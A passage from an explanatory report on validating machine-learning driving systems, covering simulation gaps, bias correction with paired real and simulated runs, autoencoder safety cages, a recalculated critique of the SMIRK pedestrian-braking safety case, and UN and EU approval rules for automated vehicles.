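|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | nothing | driving logic, car and surroundings |
| Software in the loop | driving software | car and surroundings |
| Hardware in the loop | hardware such as the control unit | some or all of its inputs and surroundings |
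| Vehicle in the loop | the car | some or all of the traffic and surroundings |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is good at revealing timing problems. A network that processes an image in 30 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer may need 90 on the chip in the car, and the test includes that delay. The images aren't necessarily more realistic, though. If the control unit receives them directly from a simulator, the test still bypasses the real lens and image sensor. To include real sensors, some laboratories project images in front of a camera or place a sensor in a chamber with artificial rain or fog.

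In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car can drive on an empty track while software adds virtual traffic. The brakes, tyres and vehicle weight are real, and a collision with a virtual car does no damage. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *VP-AutoTest*, describe a platform in China with 14 such cars. It can add virtual vehicles, pedestrian dummies and remotely driven vehicles with foam bodies. If a safety driver takes over, the driving software can keep running in parallel, so engineers can check whether it would have handled the situation.

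The real and virtual worlds have to match closely in time and position. The platform offers several ways to synchronise clocks, and the least precise is accurate to 10 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in that time. Messages from roadside equipment may take up to 200 milliseconds, in which the car moves 3 metres. Engineers have to correct for this delay, or the car will respond to outdated traffic positions.

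Cui and colleagues' cars receive the positions of virtual vehicles over a data link, so a virtual vehicle tests how the car plans and brakes, but not whether its cameras would recognise a real vehicle in the same place. The foam-bodied vehicles and dummies can test that, although a dummy may be easier or harder for a camera to recognise than a person. To judge the evidence, an assessor therefore needs to know which parts of the chain from sensor to brake were real, not just that the test was labelled "vehicle in the loop".

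### Why accurate parts can make an inaccurate whole

A simulation of a braking system combines models of the camera, the software, the brakes and the road, often from different suppliers. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, point out that the models' combined error can be unacceptable even when each model is accurate enough by itself.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. In the simulation, the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². It travels 4.5 metres before braking and 14.1 metres while braking, so it stops 1.4 metres short of the pedestrian. On the road, the camera and the brakes each add 0.05 seconds to the reaction time, and the braking is 5 percent weaker. Any one of these differences would add about 0.75 metres to the stopping distance, and the car would still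 stop in time. Together they add about 2.2 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h.

Errors in a simulation can also cancel out. If the simulated camera is too slow and the simulated brakes are too strong, the stopping distance may match that of the real car at 50 km/h. At another speed the errors no longer cancel. A supplier who corrects only the brakes also makes the whole simulation less accurate. A match at one speed is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate at others.

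Engineers can use a sensitivity analysis to look for the errors that matter most. In the Morris method, they start from random settings, change one parameter at a time and record how much the stopping distance changes. With 20 parameters and 10 starting points, this takes 10 × (20 + 1) = 210 runs. The analysis shows which parameters need accurate measurement, but it can't reveal an effect that every model leaves out, such as a dirty lens. Barbedienne and colleagues found no established method for calculating the credibility of a complete toolchain from that of its parts. An authority's credibility assessment therefore has to cover the complete toolchain as well as each model.

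### Simulators that are neural networks

Some newer simulators learn from recordings instead of relying on artists and hand-written physics. Neural rendering reconstructs a recorded street so that it can be shown from other viewpoints. Other networks generate new images or video, or control simulated road users. Of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, six used neural rendering to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and 14 used diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators.

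These simulators can produce far more realistic images than conventional ones because they are built from recordings of real streets. They are less reliable when the simulated car does something the recording car didn't. If the recording car stayed in its lane and the new software steers 2 metres to the left, the camera should now see part of the street behind a parked van. No recording contains that view, so the network fills it in from what it learned elsewhere and may show an empty pavement where a child was standing.

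A close match between generated and recorded images is therefore not enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss Waymo's announcement of a world model, a network that generates data for several sensors together and lets engineers control the scene. They call for tests of whether such simulators remain correct from new viewpoints, whether other road users react plausibly, whether objects stay the same from one moment to the next, and whether camera and lidar data agree. They also want the test data kept separate from the simulator's training data. If the driving network and the simulator are trained on the same recordings, both may lack the same rare situations, and the car could pass without being tested on them.

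Developers can use such a simulator without assuming that it is correct. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Nvidia that works with any simulator, including one that recreates sensor data from recorded drives. Engineers run some events both in reality and in the simulator, then use the differences to correct the remaining simulated results. In driving experiments, the method needed considerably fewer real-world samples for an equally precise estimate.

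### Why more runs cannot remove a simulator's bias

Suppose a system fails in a share r of real encounters and a share s of simulated ones. After n independent runs, the average squared error of the simulated estimate is

(s − r)² + s(1 − s) / n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The first is the simulator's bias, and it stays the same after a billion runs.

If the system fails in 0.2 percent of real encounters and 0.1 percent of simulated ones, a thousand simulated runs typically give a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to about 0.3 percent, which includes the real rate. A million runs narrow the interval to between 0.094 and 0.106 percent, which excludes the real rate. The extra runs make engineers more confident in an estimate that is half what it should be. The 3/n bound also applies only to the simulator, so a million simulated passes show that the system rarely fails there,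 not that it rarely fails on the road.

Paired runs can correct the bias. If F is a result on the road and G the simulated result for the same situation, Luo and colleagues estimate the average on the road as

(1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σⱼ βG′ⱼ

The first sum covers n pairs, the second covers k further simulated runs, and β is the weight given to the simulator. Suppose a car brakes harshly on 3 percent of 200 real trips, on 2 percent of the simulated versions of those trips, and on 2.5 percent of 10,000 other simulated trips. With β = 1, the estimate for the road is 3 − 2 + 2.5 = 3.5 percent.

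How much real driving this saves depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ²k / (k + n)) · Var(F)

With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulated runs, the engineers need about a fifth as many real trips as they would without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, they still need three-quarters as many. Beyond a certain point, more simulated runs barely help, and only a better simulator or more real trips will improve the result. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related correction to robots.

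The method works best for events common enough to appear in the paired data. If none of the 200 real trips ends in a crash, the pairs contain almost no information about how wrong the simulator is about crashes, so Luo and colleagues treat rare, extreme outcomes as a separate problem. The pairs also have to come from the kind of driving the car will do. A new camera or a retrained network may change the relationship between simulator and road, so the engineers have to check whether the old pairs still apply.

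### Monitors tuned on synthetic images

The reality gap affects a safety cage as well as the network it monitors. Suppose developers train an autoencoder on simulated images, and its reconstruction errors on ordinary simulated images follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A monitor with an error threshold of 0.133 accepts 95 percent of these images. Real images contain camera noise and fine textures that the simulator leaves out. If these raise the average error to 0.14 with the same spread, the monitor rejects 64 percent of ordinary real images, which makes the car almost unusable.

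The monitor can also accept images that it should reject. Keser and colleagues' monitor caught all the artificial raindrops but accepted about a third of the images with real rain.

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that real and synthetic images can look alike but produce different internal values in a network. A monitor that has recorded the network's internal patterns only for synthetic images may therefore raise an alarm on an ordinary real street.

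Developers can reduce false alarms by setting the threshold on real images from the ODD. Measuring how many dangerous errors the monitor catches is harder, because that requires real images of dangerous situations. Developers can collect real images of rain or fog and check whether the monitor does as well on them as on simulated ones, but they usually have only simulated images of a child running out in front of the car.

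## A complete example: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

Carmakers seldom publish the evidence behind a braking system, so outsiders can rarely check how its safety cage and simulated tests fit together. SMIRK is an exception. Borg and colleagues released the test results and a complete safety case for the component that recognises pedestrians. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes the images, which AI Sweden's partners can obtain. RISE, the research institute responsible for SMIRK, rules out any use in real vehicles. Readers can recalculate the results from the published tables, and some of the recalculated figures are worse than the published conclusions suggest.

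### From one sentence to measurable limits

The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which rules out both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. The team addressed each failure with a requirement for the recognition component, which consists of the detector and the safety cage. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a time to collision (TTC) below 4 seconds, and it must reject false detections that don't resemble the training data.

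Testers can't measure either of these directly, so the team added numerical limits, mostly adapted from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. The team also required the component to work for pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. The design doesn't cover people sitting or lying on the road.

The requirements on size and appearance came from a formal inspection, in which reviewers searched the document separately before comparing their findings. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many problems remain. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to spot.

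### From the radar to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a pedestrian is crossing 59 metres ahead.

1. The radar software calculates a TTC of 3.9 seconds. This is below the limit, so it starts the recognition component.
2. The detector, a YOLOv5 network, searches the latest camera image and draws a box around the pedestrian.
3. An autoencoder checks the part of the image inside the box. The cage rejects the detection if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.
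4. A rule engine checks whether the detection is physically plausible. One of its rules is that pedestrians don't fly.
5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

In the simulator tests, the recognition component typically took 22 milliseconds per image and never more than 52, within the 100 milliseconds available at ten images per second.

Four seconds is very early for full braking. Braking at 8 m/s², the car in the example stops after 14 metres, about 45 metres short of the pedestrian, who might have left the road by the time the car arrived. In the simulations after the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. SMIRK's limit comes from PeVi, the pedestrian warning system from the earlier search experiments, but SMIRK brakes by itself and doesn't need the extra time a driver needs to react to a warning. Borg and colleagues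 checked that 4 seconds is enough for the car to stop, but that check doesn't show whether braking could safely start later.

### Three choices in the safety cage

The autoencoder originally received the whole camera image. It reacted well to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but barely to a cone in place of a pedestrian. The team therefore switched to the area around the detection. They tried a square centred on the bounding box, the whole box padded with grey, and the contents of the box stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian, and found that stretching worked best.

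Because of this choice, the cage now checks very little of the surroundings. It also can't act until the detector has drawn a box, so it can cancel braking but never start it. Whenever the cage wrongly rejects a detection, the system therefore misses a pedestrian.

The autoencoder check is also switched off for objects closer than 10 metres. At close range, the reconstruction errors for cylinders and people overlapped, probably because the training data contained few close-ups. The team compared running the check at all distances with running it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 metres. The 30-metre setting separated people from cylinders well but would have left the cage inactive over much more of the road, so the team chose 10 metres as a compromise. This also helps when someone steps out right in front of the car, because a doubtful autoencoder result can't then prevent braking.

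The third choice is that once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show. The operational design domain (ODD) allows only one object at a time, so the software doesn't have to work out which of several objects it rejected earlier.

Permanent rejection greatly reduces ghost braking. Suppose the cage correctly rejects a cone in 90 percent of images. If the car could brake on any of ten images, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be 65 percent. With permanent rejection, the cage's decision on the first image is usually final, so the chance is about 10 percent.

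For pedestrians, the rule makes the system less safe. If the cage wrongly rejected an image of a person without this rule, the next image, a tenth of a second later, would usually correct the mistake. With permanent rejection, a cage that wrongly rejects 10 percent of such images keeps the car from ever braking for the person in about one encounter in ten. This is a poor trade-off for a system that starts braking so early. The car in the example could wait another three seconds, or about 30 images, and still stop in time, but the rule ignores all of those images after one wrong rejection.

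### Which figures the networks learned from

The team divided the simulator's eight human figures and five grey shapes into three groups, so that no figure appeared in more than one.

| Use | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | casual man, business casual woman, business man | cylinder |
| Internal tests | casual woman, business casual man | sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | business woman, child, construction worker | cube, pyramid |

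Engineers from Infotiv, a consulting firm that took no part in developing the networks, led the verification. This separation is useful because developers who see the final test data can unintentionally tune a network to it.

The team also compared the age and sex of the figures with Swedish accident statistics. The full collection of eight has four men, three women and one child, which is close to the proportions among pedestrians killed in Sweden, though with somewhat more women. But the training group has two men, one woman and no child, so the networks had no examples of children to learn from.

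The images contain little variety apart from the figures. Each person moves in a straight line at constant speed, and the car with the camera stands still. Nothing else appears unless someone scripts it, and only the clouds change. About 2 percent of the development images show no pedestrian, and roughly one image in 430 shows a cylinder. Without these few cylinders, the detector could not learn to distinguish people from shapes.

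The team chose among the versions of the detector produced during training by their average precision at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, a single score that combines missed and false detections. YOLOv5 normally gives 90 percent of the weight to a score that also rewards tighter boxes. The simpler score is easier to explain to an assessor, and a braking system gains little from a perfectly placed box.

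### Results with and without the cage

The verification data consist of 208,884 images. The table compares the results with the limits as the requirements state them.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
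| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces twice as many false positives as the limit allows. Adding the autoencoder reduces them to well below the limit but raises the miss rate within 50 metres about eighteenfold, though that rate stays under its own limit.

The requirement for the last row says that 99 percent of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent can have more. In the results, however, Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3 percent with a limit of 3 percent and record a pass. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake. By the written requirement, the complete system fails, although the detector alone passes.

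The false-positive rates depend heavily on how many images of shapes the testers included. Subtracting the results for the three human figures from the totals leaves 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids. Without the safety cage, the detector drew 456 false boxes on these. It was wrong about nearly half the shapes, and the overall rate is low only because more than 99 percent of the images show people or an empty road. With a third as many shapes, the detector would have met the limit without the cage. On a road with more traffic cones than pedestrians, its false-positive rate might be far higher than 0.21 percent.

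With the autoencoder, the safety cage rejected all 456 false boxes on these shapes. Most of the remaining false positives are badly placed boxes around the child at more than 80 metres. Braking for these would not be ghost braking, the hazard that matters here, because the child is there.

By the published definition, a miss occurs only when the detector draws no box, but the tables seem to use a stricter method that also counts a pedestrian with a badly placed box as a miss. Among the 1,031 images of people partly outside the camera's view, the 866 hits and 165 misses account for every image, leaving none for the 22 false positives.

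Those 165 misses match the total for the detector alone within 50 metres, so both counts probably come from the same images. If so, the detector found everyone nearby who was fully in view and missed 16 percent of those at the edge of the image. With the autoencoder, the share missed at the edge rises to 22 percent.

### The person the cage rejected

The autoencoder caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres and very unevenly distributed. The published tables have separate rows for men, women and children, which add up to 202,712 pedestrians, the same number as in the verification data. Since that data contains only three human figures, the row for men must show the construction worker alone.

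| Figure | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business woman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

The detector recognised the worker better than either of the others, although he was not in its training data. The autoencoder then rejected 2,546 of those correct detections, compared with 13 for the woman and 203 for the child. The autoencoder's training data contained only two men and a woman in ordinary or office clothes, so the worker's clothing probably made him unfamiliar.

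All the additional misses were within 50 metres, so the worker must have been missed there in between 2,591 and 2,600 of roughly 30,650 images. That is about 8.5 percent, over the 7 percent limit, but the system still passes because the limit applies to the average of all three figures. Borg and colleagues treat children as the most difficult group and show that the child meets the limit. Within 50 metres, the child is missed in 0.81 percent of images, about a tenth of the worker's rate. Most of the child's misses are beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover.

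The autoencoder was right that the worker was unlike the training data, but the braking system should still have braked for him. Road workers belong to the ODD, and they spend more time on the road than most pedestrians. The internal tests did not reveal this problem, since the autoencoder added only 21 misses among the 135,139 pedestrian images of the casual woman and the business casual man.

Adding the worker to the training data would probably fix the rejections, but the worker could then no longer be used to test how the cage treats unfamiliar clothing. A better fix would use many more human figures than the eight in the team's collection and keep some out of training each time. Dropping permanent rejection would also help, provided the autoencoder doesn't reject the same person in every image.

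### The 38 scenarios

The team also tested the complete system in the simulator, using 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and 13 with a shape. They then repeated all 38 scenarios after randomly changing every numerical value by up to 10 percent.

SMIRK braked in all the pedestrian scenarios and never for a shape. In the original 25, it started braking as soon as the radar reported a TTC below 4 seconds. Two of them still ended in a collision, but they count as passes because passing depends only on whether SMIRK brakes.

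In one simulated collision, a woman started 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 16 m/s and ran towards it. If she ran at 3 m/s and the car braked immediately at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at about 3.4 m/s. In the test, it hit her at 15.99 m/s. The detector can't have caused this, since it reacted as soon as the radar did. Either the radar reported her very late or the simulated brakes took almost the whole time to respond, and either problem would matter in a real car.

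In the other, a woman started 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the impact speed was 3.1 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would need less than 8 metres to stop, so it must have braked late or weakly here as well. A rule that also checked the impact speed would have prompted the engineers to look for the cause.

In 20 of the 23 scenarios without a collision, the car stayed at least 12 metres from the pedestrian because it braked early. A detector that reacted a second late would therefore barely change the test results.

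Borg and colleagues selected the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations and describe them as covering every pair of values, but 25 are too few. Six figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario includes only one of them. The published list includes 21 of these pairs. The nine missing pairs all involve figures walking directly towards or away from the car. Only the business woman walks directly towards it, and only the child and the business man walk directly away.

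Some combinations may be missing because they can't test braking. A person who starts beside the road and walks parallel to it never enters the car's path. But this doesn't explain why five of the six figures never start in the middle of the road and walk towards the car, which any of them could do. The overview that RISE publishes with the code mentions no rule excluding these pairs. In about half the scenarios, the car's recorded speed is also outside its listed range, which makes the actual coverage harder to determine.

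The object tests have a more serious gap. The plan included stationary objects and objects starting on the road, but in all 13 listed scenarios the shape moves in from the side. The listed scenarios therefore omit the most obvious cause of ghost braking, an object standing still in the lane.

The scenarios could also easily miss the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of them, and in three he starts within 50 metres, which makes six runs with the randomised repeats. If the cage rejected him on the first image 9 percent of the time, there would still be a 57 percent chance of all six runs passing.

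### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out the method behind SMIRK's safety case. AMLAS has six stages and prescribes the safety case's 34 artefacts, or items of evidence. Each stage ends with its own part of the safety argument.

| Stage | What developers have to show | Main evidence for SMIRK |
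|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | which of the vehicle's safety requirements the network has to meet | system description, ODD |
| 2. Requirements | that the network's requirements follow from the vehicle's | inspection of the requirements |
| 3. Data | that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | inspection, automated data checks |
| 4. Learning | that the type of network and its settings are suitable | development log, internal tests |
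| 5. Verification | that the network meets its requirements on new data | Infotiv's independent tests |
| 6. Deployment | that it works in the complete system and stays safe in use | the 38 scenarios, log of known errors |

AMLAS leaves hazards of the whole vehicle to other processes. The SMIRK team used ISO 21448 for these and found that it fit well with AMLAS. RISE assumes that the surrounding development complies with ISO 26262, so the safety case doesn't cover failures such as a broken brake controller.

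Borg and colleagues drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard kind of diagram for safety cases. A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how narrower claims support it, and a "solution" is the evidence at the end of a branch. Other symbols mark the context, assumptions and justifications. One branch of SMIRK's argument runs as follows:

- **Goal:** the trained network satisfies the safety requirements assigned to it.
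- **Strategy:** divide these into requirements against missed pedestrians and against ghost braking.
- **Goal:** the component rejects input that doesn't resemble the training data.
- **Solution:** the safety cage.

The weakness of this branch is that its evidence is a design, which describes how the component should reject unfamiliar input. Only test results can show that it does, and those are in the verification stage, so an assessor has to follow both branches to judge the claim.

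### How much the argument depends on the cage

The safety case depends on the cage in two other places. In the verification stage, the detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives, so the component meets its requirements only with the cage. In the deployment stage, the team has to show that SMIRK monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and responds to them acceptably, and the cage is the evidence for both.

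The claim about the response is reasonable for a driver assistance system, because the driver can still brake after the cage rejects a detection. The claim about monitoring is too broad, because the cage can catch a false detection but not a missed one.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines a defeater as anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. It recommends searching for defeaters systematically because people who build a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour. The 2.3 percent of sequences with repeated misses is a defeater for the claim that SMIRK meets its performance requirements, and the rejected construction worker is a defeater for the claim that it works regardless of a person's appearance. Neither affects the claims about independent testing or correct labels, so engineers can see from the argument's structure which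 parts they have to repair.

SMIRK is still a good example despite these problems. They are visible only because the team published its counts, requirements and list of scenarios. A summary with only the four main percentages would have hidden nearly all of them.

Because the work was public, the industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. This is understandable for a research prototype, but a manufacturer seeking approval would have to take responsibility for the safety argument.

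### Limits of the simulated world

The most important limitation that Borg and colleagues acknowledge is their choice of unfamiliar objects. A cage that rejects a grey cube may not reject a deer, a road sign or a bin bag blowing across the road, because these have complicated outlines and textures, and some share features with people. The cage's perfect score on shapes is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works, but only weak evidence about ghost braking on a real road. The team regards specifying enough negative examples for simulated data as an unsolved problem.

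The radar is also simplified. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, so a child reflects the signal like a grown man. All the shapes share the signature of a simple sphere. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. This matters because if the radar doesn't report a child, the detector never receives the image.

Weather and light are ideal throughout, with the sun overhead and clean sensors. This is legitimate because SMIRK's ODD excludes rain. But a car on the road would need to recognise that it has started to rain, and the cage lost much of that ability when the team stopped giving it the whole image. A second monitor for the whole image could restore it. The team expects future designs to combine several such views.

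The results also come from a single simulator, Pro-SiVIC, one of the two in which PeVi behaved so differently under the same tests. The team recommends running SMIRK in other simulators and comparing the results with tests on a closed track. It expects the requirements to carry over to a real car largely unchanged, and the work on data and deployment to change the most. Those two stages relied most on the simulator, which supplied perfectly labelled images and a world with nothing unexpected in it.

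### What researchers have built on SMIRK

The largest extension so far is MoreSMIRK, a dataset introduced in *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the single pedestrian with groups of up to three people from each side. The four possible groupings give 8 patterns when people cross from only one side and 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 when two groups cross towards each other with six different delays, for a total of 104.

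Gu and colleagues use these patterns as a dictionary to describe real traffic. A YOLO network finds the pedestrians in a video, and the software tracks how they move across the area in front of the car. A space-filling curve, which passes through every point of a multidimensional space, then converts their positions at each moment into a single number. The sequence of numbers looks like a bar code, and the software searches the dictionary for the most similar pattern. On PIE, a dataset with more than 150 labelled videos of real crossings, the method could identify complex situations, including groups that merged or split up.

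This could help engineers find which crossing patterns their recordings lack. Gu and colleagues also suggest using it in the car to detect unfamiliar situations, since a bar code without a good match would suggest one. It would still depend on YOLO detecting the people first, and YOLO is relatively weak at separating people in dense groups. MoreSMIRK doesn't extend SMIRK's safety case to groups. The original requirements allow only one pedestrian per image, and permanent rejection is safe to implement only when there is no second object to confuse with the first.

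AMLAS, the method behind the safety case, has also developed. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) is a journal version of AMLAS, with an object detector for automated driving as a worked example. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error instead of from labelled examples.

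*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development. AMLAS supports monitoring after release, but it doesn't fully cover systems that keep learning or adapting in use, and developers have few tools for managing the evidence. SMIRK shows the need for such tools, since software that linked each requirement to its test could have caught the mismatch between 1 and 3 percent automatically.

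*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists SMIRK among existing safety cases for machine learning, then discusses a newer kind of driving network that turns camera images and written instructions into driving actions. Existing approaches are hard to apply to these networks, which may produce no boxes for a safety cage like SMIRK's to check.

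## What approval authorities require of simulation and monitoring

RISE did not have to convince an authority that SMIRK was safe, because it ruled out using SMIRK in real vehicles. A carmaker's legal duties depend on where it sells its cars. In some countries an authority examines the evidence before the first car goes on sale, while in others the manufacturer certifies its own cars and the authority intervenes only if something goes wrong.

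### Type approval and self-certification

In the European Union and Japan, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer gives the approval authority a representative vehicle and documents about the design. The authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that works for it), checks both against the regulations.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. The road safety agency NHTSA doesn't approve a car in advance, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can check for themselves whether their cars comply.

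Two UN agreements reflect this difference, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with an approval from Germany can sell the same type of car in Japan. The 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada, produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs). A GTR has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

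On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for rules on automated driving systems (ADS) under both agreements. The rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26, have the same technical basis and apply from level 3 of the automation scale upwards.

### When the rules take effect

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would start about one month after the vote. The secretary of the UN working party that drafted them gave the date as January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

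The secretary was right about Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because more than half the parties took part in the June vote and all of them voted in favour.

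The GTR has no common starting date. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted to establish it on 24 June, including the United States, China and the EU, and three that abstained. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should then start the process of adopting all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it can't. The American vote therefore created no new duty for American carmakers.

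| Rules | What they cover | Start |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | ADS from level 3 | about 30 January 2027, barring objections |
| GTR No. 26 | ADS from level 3 | established 24 June 2026, then up to each country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | fully automated vehicles in three uses | September 2022 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises | 22 September 2024 |
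| China's GB 44721:2026 | ADS at levels 3 and 4 | 1 July 2027 for new types, a year later for all |

The dates for China come from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking in a predefined car park. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated parking a manufacturer can have approved.

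None of the rules in the table would apply to a production version of SMIRK, because it brakes only in an emergency, and UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The new UN rules contain few fixed tests. They rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

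A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks from the first design until the last car is off the road. It covers who can stop a release, what training staff need and how the company passes safety requirements to suppliers, among other things. The authority audits this system. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it would verify, for example, that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of automated driving and sets out who is responsible for safety. An audit can establish that the company has a procedure for dealing with failed tests, but it gives no direct evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians.

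That evidence belongs in the safety case, which the manufacturer builds from claims, arguments and evidence, much as the SMIRK team did with AMLAS. The safety case has to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The rules don't define this driver in numbers. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers explain how they have applied the standard. They can compare the ADS with a model of a human driver or define the behaviour expected of a good one, and the guidance doesn't recommend one method over the other.

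The EU regulation also lets the manufacturer set the safety target, but gives an example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's research centre, stress that this figure is only an illustration, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer can choose another measure if it can justify the comparison with similar transport services.

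Road tests alone can't establish before approval that the death rate is below one per 10 million hours. Under the 3/A rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to be 95 percent confident. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years, and any software change in that time would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still counted.

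The UN rules combine simulation with tests on tracks and public roads. The track tests try out the car's real sensors and brakes using dummies and other targets, and the road tests take place in ordinary, unscripted traffic.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events, and the vehicles have to record data for this purpose. Regulators are still deciding which events to count. In a European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3 percent, and time to collision (TTC) did so with 83.2 percent. The study used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The drivers were human, so the same measures may work less well for an ADS that keeps a perfect distance from every vehicle it detects.

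### Checking the simulator

Before an authority can rely on simulated tests, it needs to know how accurate the simulator is. The EU regulation includes criteria for judging results from a virtual toolchain, the models and programs used to run a simulated test. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has an annex of principles for the same purpose, and the UN rules for ADS also set credibility requirements.

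Ciuffo and colleagues divide the work into toolchain management, description, verification, validation and the final credibility assessment. A made-up example shows what each involves. A manufacturer wants approval for a driverless delivery van on a fixed route. In one simulated test, the van is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The van reacts in 0.4 seconds, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 20.1 metres, 4.9 metres short of the pedestrian.

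The manufacturer first documents how it manages the toolchain: which version of each model it used, where the data came from, who ran the tests and what training they had. These records matter if, for instance, the engineers measured the brakes on a prototype with different tyres. The authority also needs to know whether the van's software has changed since the test.

The description then sets out what the simulator is for, what it assumes and what it leaves out. If the simulator gives the driving software the pedestrian's exact position, the result can support a claim about how the van brakes, but not a claim that its cameras recognise pedestrians. The description should make it obvious to the assessor that the manufacturer needs other evidence for that second claim.

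Verification checks whether the program calculates its own models correctly. If the simulator updates the van's position every 0.1 seconds, the van moves 1.5 metres between updates, so a stopping distance given to the nearest 10 centimetres may be meaningless. The engineers can repeat the run with time steps of 0.01 and then 0.001 seconds. If the stopping distance hardly changes, the step is small enough. They also run a sensitivity analysis on inputs such as road friction.

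Unlike the work described above, validation requires a real van because it compares the simulation with physical tests. The manufacturer should decide before testing what it will compare and how large a difference it can accept. In this example, it compares stopping distances and accepts a difference of up to 1 metre. It drives the van towards a dummy ten times at each of three speeds.

| Speed | Simulated stopping distance | Average on the track | Difference |
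|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.3 m | 10.7 m | 0.4 m |
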